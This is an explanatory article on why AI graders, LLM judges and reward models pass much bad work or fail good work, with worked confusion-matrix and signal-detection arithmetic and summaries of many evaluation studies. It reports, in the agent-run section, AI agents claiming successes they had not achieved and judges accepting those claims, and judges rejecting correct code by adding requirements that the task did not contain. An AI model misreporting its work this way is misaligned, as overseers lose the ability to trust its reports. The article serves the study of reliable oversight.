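# Why AI graders and reward models rarely give failing verdicts

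## What AI graders output and how to count their failing verdicts

An AI grader is a language model, or a model built from one, that assesses a piece of work, such as a school essay, a chatbot's answer, a research paper or a change to a computer program. Organisations turned to AI graders because language models produce text far faster than people can check it. Organisations now use the grades to train new models and to help decide which models to release and which code to include in a product.

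A grader is useful only if it fails the work that ought to fail. Many of the graders that researchers have tested pass most of the bad work they receive, and their scores are concentrated in the upper part of the scale. Others give mostly middling scores or reject a lot of good work. We need a few definitions and some arithmetic to distinguish these graders from one another and from a grader that simply received good work.

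### Three kinds of grader

An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to score a piece of work or to pass or fail it. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for documenting such judges, lists the parts of the prompt: a role for the model, instructions, criteria with their definitions, reference material, the input and the form of the output. The output may be a single word. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gave their judges a student's faulty program and feedback on it, and asked for the label "valid" or "invalid". In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked for a decision to accept or reject, and also for a confidence rating from 0 to 100, a reason and the evidence behind it.

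Some judges compare two answers instead of grading one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls this pairwise evaluation, and uses "pointwise" for grading each answer alone. A judge that must choose between two answers cannot fail either one, because it has to pick a winner even when both are bad.

A *reward model* takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a numerical reward r, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) writes as R(x, y) = r. In the common design, which *RRC* (2026) calls discriminative, a language model processes the text and a final linear layer turns its internal state into the score, with no written explanation. A generative reward model writes an assessment, and the reward comes from that text. A *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning, whereas an ordinary reward model scores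 only the finished answer.

Developers use these numbers during training to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a single open reward model generates every reward in the reinforcement learning from human feedback stage. Developers also use the scores to select among finished answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) samples between 8 and 128 answers to each mathematics question and keeps the one with the highest score. Neither use needs a pass mark. If all 128 answers are wrong, the selection procedure still returns one of them.

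An *AI code reviewer* is an LLM judge that receives a proposed change to a program, usually with some of the surrounding code, and returns written comments. On platforms such as GitHub, it can also give its review a formal status: an approval, a neutral comment, or a request for changes, which can block the merge. Because the written comments and the status are separate outputs, a reviewer can describe a serious bug without blocking the change.

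A *failing verdict* is any output that marks the work as unacceptable: the label "invalid", a score below the pass mark, or a request for changes that blocks a merge. Failing verdicts are mostly easy to count, except when a program cannot read the reply. Chen and colleagues lost 9 of 4,560 judgments this way, too few to matter much. Jain and colleagues initially had no usable label for about 9.7% of their judgments, which exceeded the share of bad work in their human-labelled data. Their failure rate could therefore change a great deal depending on whether a missing label counted as a pass, a fail or neither.

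### Why a low failure rate proves nothing by itself

A grader that fails 2% of the work it receives may be passing a lot of bad work, or 98% of the work may be good. Researchers on workplace appraisal have known about this problem for decades. They define *leniency* as scoring systematically above the correct level and *severity* as scoring systematically below it, so identifying either requires knowing the correct level. Cheng, Hui and Cascio (2017) point out in *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings* that ratings clustered at the top of a scale may partly reflect how well the employees really work. Tumeh, Fekri and Almolla (2026) observe in *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* that a system that checks whether nurses meet a required standard may properly give nearly everyone a high rating if nearly everyone meets it.

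The missing quantity is the *base rate of failure*, the share of the graded work that is actually bad. It cannot be determined from the grader's verdicts alone. One remedy is a *calibration set*, items with trusted human labels. Another is to plant *seeded failures*, items already known to be bad, among the work and see whether the grader fails them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, which was built entirely on planted errors, each of the 19 tasks had one version with a correct recommendation and one with a recommendation that broke exactly one of the user's requirements.

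AI graders are not all lenient when compared with human graders. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores. The other eleven models averaged below them, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lowest at 189 points below. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human scores but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. The human scores came from online practice platforms, so they are a somewhat uncertain baseline, but the 219-point gap between the most lenient and most severe models does not depend on them.

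Correlation with human scores, the usual check on a grader, did not reveal any of this. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every model in Sunkavalli's panel. Correlation measures how similarly two raters rank essays, so subtracting 200 points from every essay would not change it. Severity has to be estimated separately. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for 17 models that rated the same news summaries as human annotators, using a statistical model with one term for the summary's quality and another for the rater's severity.

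Graders can also spread their scores too narrowly. *Central tendency* means that scores bunch around the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found it in three models that assigned clinical scores from 0 to 5. They gave too few 0s and 5s and too many scores in between, especially 1s and 4s. Most errors were by one point, so agreement "within one point" looked high. *Scale compression* is the broader term for using a narrower range than the differences in quality warrant, including a narrow range near the top. On average, Sunkavalli's models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Noise in the human scores alone would produce some of that pattern. A stricter check on English essays, each scored by two human raters, confirmed compression in two of four essay sets but found none in the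 third and the reverse in the fourth.

Whether compression removes failing verdicts depends on the pass mark. If the pass mark is 3 on a five-point scale, a grader that uses only the scores 3, 4 and 5 never fails anything, even if it ranks the work perfectly.

### A worked example

When a grader gives pass/fail verdicts, its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good work that it passes, and its *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of bad work that it fails. "Positive" means "pass" here. A *false pass* is bad work that the grader passes, which happens at a rate of 1 − TNR. A *false fail* is good work that it fails, which happens at a rate of 1 − TPR.

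Take a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, grading 4,000 outputs of which 7.5% are bad. The numbers are illustrative, though close to the rates that Jain and colleagues report. Sorting the outputs by true quality and by verdict gives a table that statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 3,552 | 148 (false fails) | 3,700 |
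| Bad work | 225 (false passes) | 75 | 300 |
| Total | 3,777 | 223 | 4,000 |

The judge passes 3,777 of 4,000 outputs (94.4%) and fails 223 (5.6%), although 300 (7.5%) deserve to fail. Only 75 of its failing verdicts, about a third, are correct, so it passes three quarters of the bad outputs. The shortfall in failing verdicts looks small because the 148 good outputs it fails partly offset the 225 bad ones it passes.

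Accuracy also hides the problem. The judge is right on 3,552 + 75 outputs, or 90.7% of them, but a judge that passed every output unread would be right on 92.5%. Collot and colleagues give a similar case from practice, in which 8.3% of 1,000 responses violated a safety policy. A judge that caught 57% of the violations had higher accuracy than one that caught 76%, because the second judge raised more false alarms among the many harmless responses.

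They recommend balanced accuracy instead, the average of TPR and TNR. It does not change with the base rate, because each rate is calculated from only one kind of work. The example judge scores 60.5% and the pass-everything judge 50%, the same as a coin flip. Balanced accuracy still combines two rates into one number, so a judge with a TPR of 25% and a TNR of 96% would also score 60.5%. Anyone interested in the failures that a judge misses needs to see both rates.

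The two rates also determine how the pass rate responds when the work gets worse. If g is the share of good work, then

pass rate = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR).

Each additional percentage point of bad outputs lowers the pass rate by TPR + TNR − 1 percentage points, which is 0.21 in this case. If half of the outputs were bad instead of 7.5%, the judge would still pass 85.5% of all outputs. In the extreme case, a judge with a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0% passes every output, regardless of quality. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce its correction for judge errors.

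### Poor discrimination and a low threshold

A TNR of 25% can arise in two ways. The grader may barely distinguish good work from bad, or it may distinguish them but have a low threshold for passing work. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of the grader's ability to distinguish good work from bad and its threshold for passing work.

The theory treats every piece of work as producing an impression of quality somewhere along a line. Good work tends to land higher than bad work, but the two distributions overlap. The grader passes whatever lands above a certain point, its *pass threshold*. The distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations, is called d′ and measures discrimination. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is the criterion, c. Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to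 Acceptability Judgments*, apply both measures to people who judge whether sentences are acceptable. With "pass" in place of "acceptable", their formulas read

d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(1 − TNR)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For the example judge, z(0.96) is 1.75 and z(0.75) is 0.67. That gives a d′ of about 1.08 and a c of about −1.21. A negative c means a lean towards passing. (Chen and colleagues count "reject" as the positive answer, so in their paper a negative c means a lean towards rejecting.)

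Both numbers are poor. A d′ of 1.08 means that the distributions overlap heavily, and the threshold lies more than one standard deviation below the neutral point. Moving it to the neutral point while leaving discrimination alone would bring TPR and TNR to about 70% each:

| Judge | TPR | TNR | Share passed | Accuracy | Failing verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 92.5% | none given |
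| Example judge | 96% | 25% | 94.4% | 90.7% | 34% |
| Same d′, neutral threshold | 70% | 70% | 67% | 70% | 16% |

The neutral judge catches about 211 of the 300 bad outputs instead of 75, but it also fails about 1,090 good ones instead of 148. That is roughly seven additional false fails for every additional bad output caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains that the best threshold depends on the base rate and the payoff of each outcome, and that at a given level of discrimination, reducing one kind of error increases the other. If a false pass and a false fail are equally harmful, the best threshold for the example judge is even lower than −1.21, near −2.3, and the judge would pass more than 99% of the work. If passing bad code in a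 payment system is a hundred times as harmful as a needless second look, −1.21 is far too low. Whether a grader is too lenient therefore depends partly on the harm from each error, and its users ought to state how they weigh those harms.

These calculations assume two bell curves of equal width, which cannot be tested with a single pair of rates. The distinction between a grader's threshold and its ability to detect errors has experimental support. Chen and colleagues showed five models the same restaurant recommendations with increasingly elaborate accounts of how an assistant had checked them. Together, the models rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations at every level of detail. In the most susceptible model, though, rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, so its threshold had moved towards rejection without its detection of errors getting worse. The models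 were always shown the evidence against each flawed recommendation, so the result may not apply to flaws that are hard to find.

Trying to move the threshold can also change discrimination. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, changes only the threshold. Across 168,000 trials with three models, raising the temperature both shifted the threshold and improved discrimination.

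A grader may pass flawed work because it missed the flaw, or because it found the flaw and passed the work anyway. Better detection mainly helps with the first fault, and a lower tolerance for flaws mainly helps with the second. TPR and TNR are calculated from final verdicts alone, so they can't show which fault caused a particular false pass.

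## How often language-model judges fail work that people judged bad

Comparisons with human labels show that LLM judges can pass much of the bad work or fail much of the good work, and sometimes the same model does both. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on recordings of AI agents using a computer. It passed 97% of the successful runs but failed only 69% of the unsuccessful ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-4o on short Python functions. It failed 98% of the faulty functions but also 26% of the correct ones. When also asked to explain its verdict and repair the code, it failed 73% of the correct functions.

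A model's leniency therefore depends on the task, the prompt and the human standard, and the published studies differ in all three.

### Judges that pass bad work

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from Jain and colleagues, who found error rates similar to those in the worked example above. They used 366 faulty programs that high-school students had written for 69 Python assignments. Fourteen models each wrote feedback on every program, and the same models then labelled all of the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. They accepted a comment if it pointed out a real fault, suggested an improvement or merely explained the code. They rejected it if its advice was wrong or if it referred to code that the student had not written. The experts judged 453 of 5,973 comments invalid.

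Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments and failed fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR (53.5%) and the lowest TPR (83.8%). By the signal detection formulas given earlier, its d′ is about 1.07, nearly the same as the example judge's 1.08, but its criterion is −0.45 instead of −1.21. So Gemini 2.5 Pro probably caught more invalid comments because its pass threshold was higher, and was little better than a typical judge at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

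Adding judges did not help much. A majority vote of all fourteen correctly rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback (the true negative rate, or TNR), and letting four judges who voted to reject overrule the rest raised this only to 30.9%. The judges' estimates of how much of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback was valid ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, compared with the experts' 92.8%. At least one judge was therefore too severe on that feedback overall, although the average judge was too lenient.

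These models date from 2025 or earlier. Sun and colleagues tested more recent ones on a different task. They collected 1,019 recordings of agents carrying out instructions on websites, phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. Three annotators labelled each run as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. Fifty-seven percent of the runs had failed. Each of 27 model judges received the agent's written reasoning, its actions, and the last five screenshots, and gave a verdict. The table shows the results for six of these judges on all the runs and on a subset of 284 hard ones.

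| Judge | TPR, all runs | TNR, all runs | TPR, hard runs | TNR, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 87.9% | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

On the full set, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly passed and wrongly failed work at similar rates. Most of the other judges leaned towards passing, and a few, including Claude Haiku 4.5, leaned towards failing. In two thirds of all the errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. Much of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.8 seems to come from their different thresholds for passing work, since their d′ values are fairly close (about 2.4 and 2.6) while their criteria are about −0.68 and −0.06.

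The judges did worse on Sun and colleagues' hard runs, which were mostly ones that the annotators had disagreed about. Of these runs, 70% were failures, and in many the agent's last message claimed a success that it had not achieved. Claude Opus 4.8's d′ drops to about 1.0, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the student feedback, and GPT-4o's drops to about 0.4. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 69.7% of the hard runs correctly, which is no better than failing every one of them. These results show that a judge with a good TNR on an average sample can have a much worse one where failures look like successes, but the rates do not describe ordinary work, because the subset consists of cases that confuse people.

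Claude Opus 5, a later model, has a fairly high TNR on a narrower task. *CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write programs that scan other code for security flaws, and uses Opus 5 to assess the agents' working process and their understanding of the flaw. In 400 assessments, Opus 5 passed 267 of the 281 cases that a majority of three human annotators accepted (95%) and failed 101 of the 119 that the majority rejected (a TNR of 85%).

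### Error counts depend on how much of the work is bad

In that comparison, Claude Opus 5 was three times as likely to give the wrong verdict on a case people had rejected as on one they had accepted. It passed 18 of the rejected cases and failed 14 of the accepted ones. Those counts are close only because people had accepted more than twice as many cases as they had rejected.

Where most of the work is bad, raw counts mislead in the opposite direction. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, judged whether passages answered a search query. The passages came from the 2019 and 2020 editions of a public test of search engines, for which human assessors had rated each passage from 0 ("non-relevant") to 3 ("perfectly relevant"). When asked for a yes or no, the models rated 19% to 45% of the passages too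 high and 2% to 11% too low. On the four-point scale, they rated 45% to 67% too high and 5% to 12% too low. They often called irrelevant passages marginally or moderately relevant, but rarely gave them the top score.

Yu and colleagues conclude that overrating is a systematic bias in all four models. However, a judge cannot rate an irrelevant passage too low, and most of the passages were irrelevant. The published error shares and agreement statistics together imply that assessors considered only about 27% of the 2019 passages relevant. Dividing the errors by the number of passages on which each kind could occur gives the following approximate rates for the yes/no verdicts:

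| Judge | Relevant passages failed | Irrelevant passages passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 14% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 23% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 26% |

Only Gemma was clearly lenient. Llama failed relevant passages more often than it passed irrelevant ones, and the other two made both errors at similar rates. Results were similar on the 2020 passages, about 15% of which were relevant. So the yes/no verdicts do not show a general bias towards passing. The four-point scale may make the models look more lenient than they are, because every error on a passage that deserves a 0 is an overrating.

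Yu and colleagues found less overrating when they had models score passages from 0 to 3 and counted a 2 or higher as relevant than when they asked the models directly for a yes or no. This pass mark is the convention for the search test, so a judge that gives a 1 to a passage deserving a 0 has still failed it.

The models' confidence was about the same on wrong verdicts as on right ones, so it did not help identify errors. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that a model assigned to the label it gave. For yes/no verdicts, it exceeded 95% for every model, whether the verdict was right or wrong. On the four-point scale, average confidence on wrong verdicts ranged from 87% to 99%.

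Yu and colleagues used another model to rewrite passages without changing their meaning, and found that length affected the scores. All four judges gave shorter versions lower scores. Lengthening passages raised the scores of those that had scored low, but could lower the scores of highly rated ones. Changing active sentences into passive ones made no consistent difference.

Other claims of leniency rest only on counts of errors. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60% to 65% of its three best small judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. This indicates leniency only if fewer than about 60% of the answers were wrong. Sun and colleagues count three false passes for every false fail across their 27 judges. Their sample contained more failures than successes, which explains some but not most of that ratio.

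### Scores that run low or bunch together

Judges that use a longer scale often score lower than people do, as all but one of Sunkavalli's twelve models did on the Brazilian essays. He also had eleven of these models score 1,400 English essays from four sets, each essay also scored by two trained human raters. All eleven models scored below the humans on all four sets. Averaged over the sets, the models scored between 12% and 31% of the score range below the humans, while the two human raters differed from each other by 1% or less. Llama 3.3 70B, the one lenient model on the Brazilian essays, scored 19% of the range below the humans on the English ones.

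Such differences are large enough to turn passes into fails. In one English essay set, Sunkavalli put the pass mark at 4 out of 6 and used one human rater's scores as the standard. Depending on the judge, it failed between 11% and 86% of all essays when this rater had passed them, with a median of 66%. The second human rater failed only 4% of all essays when the first had passed them.

Severity can also change between versions of a judge model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. Rewording the scoring instructions barely changed the ranking of judges by severity in Portuguese, but changed it considerably in English.

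For a stricter check of scale compression, Sunkavalli sorted the same English essays by one rater's score and compared the judges with a second rater, whose errors were independent of the sorting. In the two sets that confirmed compression, all eleven judges graded more severely, relative to the second rater, as the essays got better. The set that showed the reverse consisted of long narratives.

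Models from the second half of 2026 also give low scores. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on samples from seven benchmarks with human ratings. For each written criterion, the judges chose among ordered levels of quality. In six of the seven samples that used such levels, all three models gave lower scores on average than the human raters. The gap was widest for essays by English learners, where the human raters put 36% of scores in the top two levels and no model put more than 4.2% there. Neither more reasoning effort nor each company's more expensive model removed the gap.

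Part of that gap comes from how Rao and Callison-Burch processed the human ratings. Nearly half of the essay scores fell halfway between two levels, and they rounded these up, which raised the average by almost a quarter of a level. They also list several explanations that their data cannot separate. The models may apply the criteria too literally, share tendencies from training, or be biased against the top levels, and the human raters may have followed conventions that the criteria do not mention. The essays do contain enough information for better scoring. Decider, a model that Perplexity trained to choose among fixed answers, matched the human score on 51.0% of them, about as often as a human rater did (51.4%), while the three general models matched it on 14% to 30%.

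Some judges show almost no average error. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, the judge's scores averaged 0.01 points below those of human reviewers who graded blind. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but the judge's scores for individual solutions also stayed within the range of human disagreement.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* shows how bunching affects verdicts in clinical scoring. GPT-5 scored 597 drawings of a clock, a common test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5, with about 100 drawings for each correct score. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. It gave a 5 to more of the drawings that deserved a 4 (26) than of those that deserved a 5 (22). Showing it 30 scored examples, five for each score, raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but on the worst only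 from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical terms from the prompt, in case they made the model cautious, made the scoring worse.

None of these one-point errors changes a screening result, because clinicians treat any score of 3 or lower as a sign of impairment. A 0 and a 1 both fail, and a 4 and a 5 both pass. At that pass mark, GPT-5 failed 88% of the impaired drawings and passed 81% of the intact ones. The other models erred heavily towards failing. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 99% of the impaired drawings but passed only 28% of the intact ones. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 31% of the intact drawings, and GPT-5.4 passed 45%. Scores that bunch around the middle of the scale would let bad work pass if the pass mark were low, but with a pass mark this high they mostly cause good work to fail.

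### Judges that reject correct code

Jin and Chen report the most extreme false-fail rates. They took more than 700 short programming tasks from three public benchmarks and paired a correct solution to each with a faulty one, so half of the code was bad. Five models had to decide, without running the code, whether it met the written requirement. Each model was tested with three prompts. The shortest requested only a yes or no, a longer one also requested an explanation after the verdict, and the longest requested an explanation and corrected code if the verdict was no. The table gives the results for HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks, with the false-fail rate first and the false-pass rate second.

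| Judge | Verdict only | Plus explanation | Plus explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |

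Even with the shortest prompt, every model failed at least a quarter of the correct solutions. The longest prompt made all five stricter. For GPT-4o, it eliminated four false passes but added 77 false fails, lowering overall accuracy from 86% to 63%. On a second benchmark, MBPP, GPT-4o's false-fail rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. The explanation alone made GPT-4o, Claude and Llama stricter on HumanEval but made Mistral more lenient.

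The prompts put the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation could not have changed the verdict by making the model examine the code more closely. Instead, the request for an explanation seems to have moved the model's threshold for failing the code. The longest prompt called for further text only after a "no", which may have suggested that the code contained a fault, though that is a guess.

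Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 false fails. In 48%, the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the code would fail. In 14%, it added a requirement that was not in the task. In 13%, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where "at most" was correct, and in 12% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. The models were mostly wrong about what the code did, rather than simply holding it to a high standard.

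### Judges that receive the correct answer

The judges of student feedback, agent runs and code had to work out for themselves whether the work was right, which is much harder than comparing an answer with a correct one. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, 600 difficult questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and the verified answers. Combining the models with different prompts and amounts of reasoning produced 60 versions of the judge, which on average classified 96.5% of the answers correctly.

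That figure is probably somewhat too high. For 553 of the 600 answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the judge versions had given it, so an error shared by nearly all of them would count as correct. They resolved the other 47 by hand.

The few remaining errors were not consistently false passes or false fails. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false passes. Detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. Reducing the amount of reasoning affected neither leniency nor accuracy. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors on 600 answers, so a few verdicts can change leniency by a large amount.

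Giving a judge the correct answer for reference can also make it too severe, if it marks anything missing from that reference as wrong. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. A human annotator had checked each answer for false statements, using outside sources where necessary. Seven LLM judges received the question, the answer and a short reference answer. One prompt told them to fail any answer containing a claim that the reference did not support. Another told them to fail only answers that contradicted the reference or contained a false claim. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference should therefore fail under the first prompt and pass under the second.

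For most combinations of judge and answering model, the second prompt improved agreement with the human labels and made false fails a smaller share of the judge's errors. Only the prompt changed, so in those combinations part of the judge's apparent severity came from an instruction that did not match what the human annotator was checking. The size of this effect did not depend only on how capable the judge was.

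*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a similar lean toward failing answers on legal questions, where the judge had the official answer. The judge passed 85% of the answers that human raters accepted (TPR) and failed 97% of those they rejected (TNR). It sometimes failed answers that the raters accepted as consistent with the official answer but less specific.

Judges can still be lenient when they have a reference solution. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 224 handwritten exam answers by high-school students, converted to text. The judges also received a reference solution and a marking scheme that assigned points to each step. Their scores differed from the expert's by two points or more in 26% to 49% of cases. A second human marker checked 50 of the answers and never differed from the expert by that much. Mao and colleagues examined Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large disagreements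 with the expert. In 41% of them, the disagreement was mainly about how heavily to penalise an error, and the judge often gave partial credit for reasoning that was not there. In another 31%, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 28% involved skipped steps and unusual notation.

### What could explain the direction of error

The table below lists the pass/fail results from lowest to highest TNR. Some rates are calculated from published counts, and the clock-drawing rates use the screening threshold as the pass mark.

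| Judge and work | Share of bad work | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 14 models, feedback on student programs (Jain and colleagues) | 7.5% | above 96% | below 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B, search passages (Yu and colleagues) | 73% | 86% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, agent runs (Sun and colleagues) | 57% | 97% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5, work on code scanners (*CheckerBench*) | 30% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, agent runs (Sun and colleagues) | 57% | 91% | 89% |
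| Judge with official answer, legal questions (*Beyond Case Law*) | 28% | 85% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, Python functions, verdict only (Jin and Chen) | 50% | 74% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, clock drawings (*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*) | 66% | 28% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, Python functions, with explanation and repair (Jin and Chen) | 50% | 27% | 100% |

The share of bad work does not explain the order. GPT-4o leaned towards passing when 57% of the work was bad and towards failing when 50% was. A judge that sees one item at a time also gets no direct information about how much of the remaining work is bad.

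The choice of model matters. Sun and colleagues gave every judge the same runs and instructions, but TPR ranged from 73% to 99.8% and TNR from 46% to 92%. Sunkavalli's 219-point spread also comes from models scoring the same essays with the same instructions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether judges recognise responses that violate human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar missed at least 14 violations for every false alarm, but about five when the prompt included examples.

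The evidence for the effect of the prompt is equally good, since several experiments changed only the prompt. Judges became more severe when Jin and Chen asked for a repair, and generally less severe when Valjakka and colleagues changed the criterion. The examples in a prompt can have a lopsided effect. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of example verdicts that were acceptances, in a task where people and the judge assessed answers to questions about videos. With mostly accepting examples, the judge accepted 86% of the answers in one dataset and 83% in the other, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than people did. With mostly rejecting examples, its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate. Its agreement with people on individual answers was only fair throughout, so a similar acceptance rate did not mean that it accepted the same answers.

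The scale's format can also shift the result. In a separate test, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had people and models rate how toxic sentences were. On a scale from −3 to 3, the models' ratings were on average 0.31 points too high after conversion to a 7-point scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect the models read 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Longer instructions reduced the error.

Much of this leniency probably comes from failures that are hard to see. On Sun and colleagues' hard runs, the share of successful runs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly passed fell only from 97.5% to 90.7%, while the share of failed runs it correctly failed fell from 80.3% to 45.5%. Those failed runs often contained a confident claim of success, and the judges relied heavily on the agent's own text. When Sun and colleagues removed the text describing the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of the verdicts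 changed, compared with only 5% to 7% when they changed the screenshots.

The same explanation may account for some of the contrast between Jain and colleagues' results and Jin and Chen's, but the results don't show how much. Language models wrote the invalid feedback on student programs, and it probably sounded plausible, whereas many of the faults in Jin and Chen's functions were deliberate changes to correct code. The two experiments also used different prompts, models and standards. A harmless but useless comment counted as valid feedback, while a function had to meet the whole requirement. An experiment that gave the same judge both kinds of fault, with the same prompt, would help separate these effects.

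Differences between human standards may also be a cause, but most of the studies did not isolate them. Sun and colleagues' annotators failed any run in which the agent gave a correct answer without obtaining or checking it on the computer. The judges' instructions contained the same rule, but a judge that applied it loosely would appear lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch's models may look harsh because the people who rated the essays followed customs that nobody wrote down for the models.

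Newer models are not always stricter. Claude Opus 4.8 caught many more failed runs than GPT-4o, but some new versions of the essay judges were stricter than the ones before them and others were more lenient. None of the studies reran the student-feedback test on models from late 2026, so it is unclear how well its true negative rate (TNR) of less than 25% applies to them.

Errors that different companies' models share are harder to attribute to one model or version. On all of Rao and Callison-Burch's samples with ordered levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human ratings. The shared criteria, the rounded labels and similar training could each produce some of that agreement. The human ratings that developers use in training also have biases.

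## What models learn from lenient human ratings

Managers who grade their staff on a five-point scale hardly ever use the two lowest grades. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) compares published grade distributions, including those from a survey of 63 of the Fortune 100 and from a multinational firm with more than 6,000 managers in Germany and the United States. The most common grade was usually the middle one or the one above it, and many more employees were at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

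Language models learn from text people wrote, and developers often tune them further on ratings people gave. A model could therefore have learned a habit of grading favourably. It could also respond to the pressures that make people lenient, such as knowing that a low grade will cost someone money. If the habit is the only cause, telling the model what is at stake should not change its grades.

### Why people give lenient ratings

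Supervisors often want to rate accurately but also care about the person they are rating. Rilke and Sliwka trace this idea to a model by the economists Prendergast and Topel. In a simple version, a supervisor whose best estimate of someone's performance is e loses (r − e)² for inaccuracy by giving a rating r, but gains k for each extra point because it helps the employee. The supervisor's best choice is then r = e + k/2. Everyone's rating rises by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same but fewer people fall below a fixed pass mark.

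An experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka (2024) produced much the same pattern. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to type out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Other participants, acting as supervisors, each saw a worker's result on one randomly chosen page and gave a rating from 0 to 100, which was supposed to reflect the percentage of correct answers on all ten pages. Some supervisors also learned that the worker would receive $1 plus two cents per rating point. For the same observed result, these supervisors gave ratings 9.7 points higher on average. The increase did not differ detectably between weak and strong results.

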